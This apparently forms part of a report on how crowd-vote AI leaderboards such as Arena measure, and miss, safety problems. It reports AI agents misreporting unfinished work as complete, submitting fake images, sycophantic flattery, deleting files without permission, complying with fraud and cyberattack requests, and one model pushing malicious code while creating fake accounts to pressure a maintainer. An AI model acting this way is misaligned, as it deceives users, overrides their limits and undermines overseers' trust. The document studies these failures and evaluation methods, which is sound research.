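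Agent Arena also assumes that users can recognize good work, since three of its four signals depend on their reactions. Arena found that agents occasionally present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing", and a user who doesn't notice may well click "approve". (Arena measures such false reports separately in its Alignment Index.) The fourth signal records whether commands run properly, but a command can run properly without doing what the user needed.

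Arena may also switch to another model mid-session if a response is likely to fail. If it leaves those sessions out of the scores, a model that often fails will score higher than it should.

### Ranking models with predicted votes

According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena launched AutoEval on 30 July 2026. AutoEval replaces new votes with predictions from a reward model, an AI system that scores an answer by how much people are likely to prefer it. Arena trained this model on millions of past votes.

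To score a new model, Arena takes real prompts and another model's answers from live battles and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model gives the two answers the numbers r_A and r_B, and the predicted vote is

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to single answers. Arena then combines the predicted votes with human votes on other models and fits the scores in the usual way. The process takes less than an hour, and Arena replaces the result once it has enough human votes.

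Arena tested the reward model by training it on votes up to the end of April 2026 and ranking models released later. The rank correlation with the live leaderboard was above 0.98. AutoEval put two models in the right order more than 90% of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. November's top two were closer than that, so AutoEval would be less dependable for deciding first place.

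The test shows that AutoEval is good at predicting votes, but not that it can recognize correct answers, because the live leaderboard it had to match also comes from votes. AutoEval keeps nearly all the assumptions behind the ordinary ranking and also assumes that past voters' tastes still apply to new models. Arena says that preferences drift and that the system has to keep learning from recent votes.

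The Remote Labor Index gives a reason for caution about using automated judges on new models. Its AI judge, calibrated on older models, overestimated the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost threefold and that of Opus 4.8 about 2.5 times, although it got the order roughly right. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

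Arena reported in September 2026 that ordinary language models used as judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people do. Arena's reward model predicted human votes 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which is a good reason to prefer it for reproducing the leaderboard.

A system that predicts votes can also help developers win them. In October, Arena used five million votes and a set of explicit quality criteria to train an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, which then reached second place on the live leaderboard. Pleasing people is much of the purpose of making pictures, but it may not be enough when answering factual questions. In the Cohere experiment, training on Arena data raised the win rate on Arena-like prompts without improving the MMLU score. If voters regularly overlook a wrong drug dose, their votes won't train a reward model to penalize it.

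## What do the rankings show about safety?

Crowd votes could be a misleading measure of safety because voters may mark a model down for refusing a dangerous request, reward it for telling them what they want to hear, or never learn that it did something harmful. Developers who want more votes would then have a reason to build models that refuse less and flatter more.

### What a refusal costs

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), Stefan Pasch analysed nearly 50,000 Arena battles, using a text classifier to find refusals. Pasch separated ethical refusals, which decline a request because it may be harmful, from technical ones, which cite a limitation such as no access to live data. Ethical refusals won significantly less often than technical refusals or ordinary answers. They did better when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and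 when the refusal was detailed and fitted the prompt.

This is to be expected, since the voter is the person whose request the model just refused. User studies outside Arena show similar reactions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reviews research that generally found people prefer refusals that give an explanation and offer an alternative over bare refusals. In the *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) experiment, people reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial help.

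Participants in the same experiment rated how ethically appropriate each reply was. The way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in their ratings, while the intent behind the request explained 0.04%. Whether a model should refuse often depends on what the user intends, so ratings that barely vary with intent are a poor guide to whether a refusal was right.

How much could this lower a model's Arena score? Suppose two models are equally good, except that one refuses some prompts that the other answers, and a refusal wins 20% of the time against an answer:

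| Share of prompts that only one model refuses | Its overall win rate | Its Arena score compared with the other's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 49.9% | 1 point lower |
| 2% | 49.4% | 4 points lower |
| 5% | 48.5% | 10 points lower |

The first row is probably closest to the number of points a model would lose by refusing only seriously dangerous requests. Arena picked 735 such requests from 180,000 real conversations, or 0.4%, when it built a set of them in late 2026, the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported in *Arena首份智能体安全榜*. Arena may have left out other dangerous requests, but a model that loses 10 points by refusing requests is almost certainly refusing many harmless ones too, and users have good reason to dislike that.

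The score combines refusals of harmful requests with refusals of harmless ones, so readers can't use it to determine whether a model is careful or merely unhelpful. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that separately measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The index also tests whether refusals hold up against common tricks for getting around them.

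### How preference data can reward agreement over truth

Flattery is a harder problem than refusal because voters enjoy being flattered. AI researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or praises them at the expense of accuracy.

A reward model trained on votes can score a wrong answer that agrees with the user above a correct one that disagrees, even when voters prefer correct answers. Suppose the model gives an answer one bonus for being correct and another for agreeing with the user. If voters notice a fifth of errors and otherwise pick at random, a correct answer beats a wrong one 60% of the time, so the correctness bonus is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If an answer that agrees with the user beats an equally accurate one that disagrees 65% of the time, the agreement bonus is ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62.

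When a user holds a false belief, the model has to either agree or correct the user. Agreeing earns a bonus of 0.62 and correcting earns 0.41, so training favours agreement, even though the same voters prefer correct answers when everything else is equal. The reward model predicts that the flattering answer will win 55% of such votes. If voters noticed half of all errors, the bonus for correcting the user would be 1.10, and training would favour the correction.

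The best-known case involves ratings from ChatGPT users, not Arena votes. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

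OpenAI had compared the update with the old version on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. Arena compares models by user reaction in much the same way, so a good Arena score would have been little protection against the same mistake.

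Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Flattering answers left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet participants rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. The flattering answers would probably have won a battle despite doing participants more harm.

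In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The audiences were language models, so the effects may not be the same size with people.

The evidence about leaderboards is much weaker than the evidence about preference signals in general. Arena found that cheerful answers win more often, but Fradkin and colleagues attributed only a small part of that advantage to tone. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick ranked 30 places above the version Meta released. This shows that a developer will tune a model for voters, but we can't tell from the ranks whether the tuned version was less safe.

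The Cohere experiment with Arena training data could have tested directly whether learning to win votes makes a model less safe, if its three copies of one model had also been tested for sycophancy and responses to harmful requests. It is reasonable to suspect that chasing votes encourages flattery, but until someone runs those tests, there is no good estimate of how much Arena has contributed to it.

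### Harm to people who don't vote

Voters may also vote for an answer that harms someone else. A person who asks for a convincing scam email and gets one has good reason to vote for it, and the people who later receive the email have no vote.

With agents, the user may not know that any harm occurred. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that models had acted against real people outside its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm. An ordinary user who had set the task and read only the final result would have voted based on whether it looked good.

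Agents also misreport their own work. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that could run commands and communicate with several people. In several cases, an agent reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them combined overreach with some form of deception. We can't estimate how common such behaviour is from a catalogue of known incidents, which probably misses the best-hidden cases.

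Some failures appear only under pressure. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) built 904 scenarios that give models conflicting instructions, provide simulated tools or escalate over several turns. The topics include honesty, manipulation and scheming. An ordinary request for a recipe or marketing copy would rarely put a model in such a position, so collecting more votes on the answers would do little to reveal these failures.

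### A failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations

Rarity would hide some failures even if voters recognized every one. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations. The chance that it does so at least once in n battles is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is 35% across the 4,262 votes behind Gemini 4 Carbon's first place in November 2026. The chance is 93% across Gemini 4 Argon's 27,193 votes, where 2.7 failures would be expected.

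Even then, the score would hardly change. If the model normally wins half its battles and loses every one in which it fails, its win rate drops from 50% to 49.995%, or by about 0.03 Arena points. By the same formula as for close rivals at the top of the leaderboard, it would take about 384 million direct battles to shrink the margin of error to the size of that drop. Arena had collected 82 million votes in total by June 2026.

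Rare dangerous answers matter much more outside Arena. A model that gives one in every 10,000 conversations would give about 100 a day if it held a million conversations daily. Votes also give a fatal error the same weight as a clumsy sentence, because either can make the model lose at most one battle.

Ruling out such a failure rate would require examining the conversations directly. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, there would be a 5% chance of finding no failures in about 30,000 conversations, so finding none in that many, with a reliable check of each, is reasonable evidence that the rate is lower. Testers can do better by concentrating on the requests most likely to cause failures.

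### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena has begun to measure some of these failures without votes. Arena says its Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October 2026, compared 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. The index covers unauthorized actions, such as deleting files without permission; deceptive completion, such as falsely claiming to have run checks; and false attribution, which ordinarily means crediting a person or source with something they didn't say or do.

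A session leaves a record, so reviewers can look for these failures even if the user didn't notice them. They can compare an agent's commands with what the user allowed, its final report with the commands it ran, and its claims about who said what with the messages and documents in the session. This improves on a vote, but it still takes judgement. For example, if a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, it isn't obvious whether it may delete an old draft.

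When a language model checks sessions for deceptive reports, its mistakes matter most if deception is uncommon. Suppose 0.5% of sessions contain a deceptive report, and the checker catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions. It will flag 1.4% of all sessions, and 71% of those flags will be false alarms. A model that reports its work honestly but in an unusual way could then look worse than one that deceives people slightly more often.

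In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models. Arena found that newer generations generally did better than older ones, but even leading models had significant failures.

This order is hard to compare with the text votes. Opus 5.5 was fifth on the text leaderboard in November, but up to 26 October Arena's leaderboard changelog showed GPT-6.1 Sol being added to the agent, web development and search leaderboards, not the text one. The order is easier to compare with performance on agent tasks. On 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked 69 models by how well they did real coding work. Opus 5.5 was second at its maximum setting, GPT-6.1 Sol was 13th, and Grok 4.7 was outside the top 15.

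Coding ability and staying within instructions therefore seem to be partly separate qualities, though data on three models from two dates six weeks apart are too limited to establish how separate. Claude Fable 5.2, which led the Coding Index by 107 points, came out a month after Arena published the first alignment results.

The Alignment Index avoids the assumption that voters recognize good work, but it keeps several others. It combines different failures into one number, so the ranking depends on how much a deleted file counts compared with a false claim. It also depends on the tasks that Arena's visitors bring, which change over time. Visitors have been able to connect the agent to their GitHub code since August, and Arena added Gmail, Google Drive and other services on 27 October. An agent with access to someone's email can do kinds of damage that were impossible in the sessions used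 for the first results.

Rare failures are also hard to detect. With 90,000 sessions and 27 models, each model had about 3,300 sessions on average. That is enough to estimate a 1% failure rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, but a failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions would have only a 28% chance of appearing at all.

### Giving every model the same dangerous requests

Arena's first agent safety ranking, published on 3 December 2026, is based on deliberate tests for failures. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, and gave each request five times to each of 15 models with downloadable weights. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection or real accounts, and other AI models judged whether they actually helped.

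凤凰网科技 reported that the agents complied in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6%, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. Fraud succeeded more often than cyberattacks (18.9% versus 11.6%).

When each request was tried five times, an average of 28.8% worked at least once, and 68.3% did for M3.1 Flash. If M3.1 Flash had the same 44.2% chance of complying with every request, 95% would have worked at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.558⁵). The actual figure is lower because the model consistently refuses some requests and repeatedly complies with others, so someone with several dangerous requests to try would soon learn which ones work.

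Agents that began by using a tool went on to comply in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that began by writing a reply. In 29.5% of cases, the agent took some action before refusing. A person who read only the last message would count those cases as safe.

The safest model in this test may not be popular. Its predecessor, Inkling-Small, ranked 68th of 69 on the November Coding Index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 24th. Weak models can also look safe because they can't finish a harmful task, so a low compliance rate isn't always a sign of good judgement. Arena describes the ranking as a preview, which did not include closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Arena plans to test those next. The test also didn't have a person argue with agents that refused.

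### Do safety rules use vote scores?

The main published safety thresholds are in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The 2025 versions tie stricter safeguards to particular dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. The companies test for these capabilities directly, and none of the three documents uses crowd votes or Arena points to set a threshold.

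Legislators have mostly used computing power to decide which models need stricter rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The European Commission may also consider benchmark results when classifying a model as a systemic risk, so it could in principle consider an Arena score, but the Act doesn't mention one.

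User preferences still influence release decisions, as the GPT-4o update showed. After withdrawing it, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests looked good.
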